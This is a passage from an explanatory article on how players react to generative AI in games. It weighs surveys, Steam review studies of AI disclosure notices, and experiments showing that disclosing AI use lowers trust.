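BCG's result may partly reflect casual players caring less about AI than keen ones, but GameDiscoverCo describes its respondents as more dedicated than the average player, and most of them were fine with AI or neutral. The questions probably matter as much as who answered them. Quantic Foundry asked about attitudes, whereas GameDiscoverCo's answers were partly about what people would accept, and a player can strongly dislike something and still put up with it. Quantic Foundry's respondents had also volunteered for an extra survey, which people with a grievance are more likely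 to do. An executive who cites BCG for reassurance, or a critic who cites Quantic Foundry, shouldn't be very confident about players in general.

None of these companies observed what people bought. Games with an AI notice sell less, but nobody has shown that dislike of AI is the reason. Burton (2025) assumed in *AI in Games* that developers who use AI declare it, so his comparison cannot separate the effect of the notice from the effect of the AI. A game with ugly generated art might sell badly even if its store page didn't mention AI.

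The cleanest test would be for Valve to show the notice to a random half of a game's visitors and compare sales between the two halves, but Valve is unlikely to do this. A decent substitute may be to take games that added an AI notice after release and compare their sales in the weeks before and after, using similar games without a notice as a control. According to fragwyz, these games tended to add the notice around January 2026, when Valve rewrote its form, so most of the games themselves presumably didn't change at the same time. An effect would still be hard to detect in games that were years old and selling slowly.

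### What players write in their reviews

Reviews are a step closer to behaviour than surveys, since the people who write them have at least tried the game. In the largest of the recent studies, Bazzaz and Cooper (2026), in *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games*, analysed 508,192 English-language reviews on Steam. They compared games that had an AI notice with games that players had tagged for procedural generation, an older technique in which software builds levels or worlds from rules that a designer has written. Steam asks each reviewer whether they recommend the game, and these are the shares who did:

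| Reviews of | Procedural generation | AI notice |
|---|---|---|
| All games | 86.3% | 68.4% |
| Paid games | 86.9% | 78.9% |
| Free games | 83.1% | 50.1% |
| Unfinished games on early sale | 85.8% | 77.8% |
| Finished games | 86.8% | 65.7% |
| Any game, after two hours' play | 91.0% | 79.5% |

The gap persisted after Bazzaz and Cooper adjusted for price, release status and playing time. But they chose a demanding comparison. Procedural generation is a selling point in certain genres, and players add the tag themselves, so the first column includes many games whose players specifically wanted procedural generation. A comparison with ordinary games that had neither label would have better shown how much AI hurts.

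Only 4.7% of the reviews of games with a notice mentioned AI, and 49.5% of those recommended the game. Without these reviews, the recommendation rate rises only from 68.4% to 69.3%, so people who mentioned AI by name account for about one point of an 18-point gap. Others may have disliked the AI's work without recognizing it as AI, or held the use of AI against the game without saying so. It is also quite possible that many of these games were not very good.

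Some players punish AI use on principle. Bazzaz and Cooper's team read 600 reviews that discussed AI, deliberately choosing mostly negative ones. One reviewer found a free game "reasonably fun" but gave it a thumbs down to stop AI art from becoming normal. More often, reviewers took AI as a sign that the developer hadn't made an effort. After spotting a few generated pictures, some began to suspect the music and script too. Others compared the developer's AI notice with the game, found more AI than the developer had declared, and objected to the dishonesty.

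Two smaller studies have opposite results, and neither is strong evidence. Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026), in *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, report more AI-related criticism in negative reviews of games with an AI disclosure notice. Their keyword search found a rate of 22.3% for games with the notice and 17.2% for games without. The plausible range for the difference runs from 3 points lower for games with the notice to 13 points higher, so there may be no difference. The sample included only 19 games without the notice, and the keywords included "lazy" and "soulless", which players applied to bad games long before AI.

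Madanamootoo and Alla (2026), in *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development*, found that games with a notice had a median of 85.9% positive reviews, which is typical for Steam. Both men co-founded companies, and Madanamootoo's sells AI tools for planning games, a conflict of interest the paper discusses. Their result contradicts Bazzaz and Cooper's less than it appears to, because it is the median for a small sample of games, whereas Bazzaz and Cooper's headline figure pools all the reviews and so gives popular games more weight.

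### Experiments on admitting AI use

To find out what disclosure itself does, researchers have to hold the work constant and change only what they tell people about it. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann did this 13 times, with more than 5,000 participants, for *The transparency dilemma* (2025). The basic design is simple:

1. Participants read about somebody doing a job, such as a professor marking essays or a designer working for a client.
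2. Chance decides which version each participant reads. In one, the person admits to using AI. In another, AI doesn't come up, or the help came from a human assistant.
3. Everybody rates how much they trust the person, and the researchers compare the averages.

Participants consistently trusted people and companies less if they disclosed AI use. Trust fell by 16% for a professor, 18% for a company that had used AI in its advertising, and 20% for a graphic designer. These percentages are drops in the average rating, so a 20% drop could mean that everyone moved from 5 to 4 on a seven-point scale. It does not mean that a fifth of the designer's clients left.

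Schilke and Reimann then tested whether the effect persisted when they changed the wording of the admission, made disclosure compulsory or voluntary, or told participants that people already knew about the AI. Trust fell in every case, though it fell less among participants who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

Trust dropped further when a third party exposed the AI use than when the person admitted it, so staying silent is risky. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* also reports this finding.

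In their 2026 paper, Schilke and Reimann try to explain the penalty. They argue that disclosure makes people see the work as less typical of how the job is done, then the worker as less committed, and then the result as less authentic. The point about commitment closely matches the Steam reviews, where Bazzaz and Cooper found that the main complaint was a lack of care. The paper also includes a replication, but Schilke and Reimann ran it themselves, so it is weaker evidence than one by researchers with no stake in the result.

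Other teams have mostly found the same thing in journalism. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes 2022 experiments in which disclosure made readers trust AI-written news less, and *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites newer work with similar results. But the same overview reports that disclosure sometimes raised trust in advertising and sometimes lowered it. It also notes that all this evidence comes from American, British and Dutch participants.

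The amount of detail in a disclosure may affect trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) had 40 people read news stories with no disclosure, a single line, or a detailed account of what the AI had done. Only the detailed account lowered trust. If the same held for games, Activision's one vague sentence on Steam would be good for business, and companies would hurt themselves by telling players which pictures are AI-made, as some players want. But the sample was very small, and Haro's figures from Steam point the other way. Successful games with AI had longer notices than flops, with a median of 22 words against 13, and their notices more often included a promise that a person had checked the work, possibly because developers who take care over a game also take care over its notice.

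The clearest contrary result is in *LLM or Human?* (2026), where machine-learning experts gave research summaries higher marks for trust and quality when they knew whether a language model had been involved. Many of them supported disclosure on principle. Experts who weren't sure who had written a summary began looking for telltale words such as "delve" and paid less attention to the science. Players do much the same when they check loading-screen art for AI by counting fingers. A clear notice might spare a studio some of that suspicion, though the experts were probably much friendlier to AI than most players who check for it.

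### Strangers and customers

Participants in an experiment know the professor or the designer only from a few lines of text, so a line about AI strongly affects their judgment. Xbox's customers have had 25 years to form an opinion of it. Someone who has loved *Halo* since childhood may not care about one strategist's posts, and people who already call the company "Microslop" have little trust left to lose. Participants also all read the disclosure, while most Xbox owners have probably never heard of Stirrup.

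Players also rely less on trust to judge quality than students do. A student can't easily check whether an essay deserved a B and has to rely on the professor. A player can find out fairly soon whether a game is any good by trying a demo, watching someone else play, or buying it on Steam and asking for a refund within two hours of play. That should make the penalty for admitting AI use smaller for games. On the other hand, many people care a great deal whether an artist is authentic, while few care about this in someone who marks essays. The direction of the findings probably applies to games better than the percentages do, and a 20% fall in a trust rating needn't mean 20% fewer sales.

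A company may lose fewer customers by hiding its AI use than by admitting it, even if getting caught would always lose it more. Suppose a studio would lose 10% of its customers if it admitted to using AI art and 15% if it got caught. With an even chance of getting caught, a studio that hides the AI loses 7.5% on average. Admitting it loses fewer customers only when the chance of getting caught is above two in three. The numbers are invented, but that chance is surely falling as image generators make fewer obvious mistakes, such as hands with six fingers. A studio that wants to be honest may have to disclose its AI use because Valve requires it, or because deceiving customers is wrong, and accept that it could lose money.

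Stirrup's posts don't fit neatly into either of Schilke and Reimann's conditions. He worked for Xbox, but Xbox had not chosen to disclose anything through him. To players, an employee saying he might be fired for telling the truth sounds more like an exposure than a disclosure by the company. Xbox may therefore have lost more trust than if it had disclosed the information itself, even though Matt Booty had already made most of it public in February.

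The University of Arizona article leaves open whether the trust penalty will fade as AI becomes common. It should fade if people distrust AI partly because it seems unusual, and that would support the idea that players would accept AI once everybody admitted to using it. So far the trend among players looks discouraging, since Quantic Foundry found that their attitudes worsened while AI use was spreading.

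Bazzaz and Cooper offer a more hopeful precedent. When *No Man's Sky* came out in 2016 with 18 quintillion procedurally generated planets, players called them repetitive and meaningless, and "procedural generation" became an insult. The developer spent the following years improving the game, and in 2025 it won Best Ongoing Game at The Game Awards for the second time.
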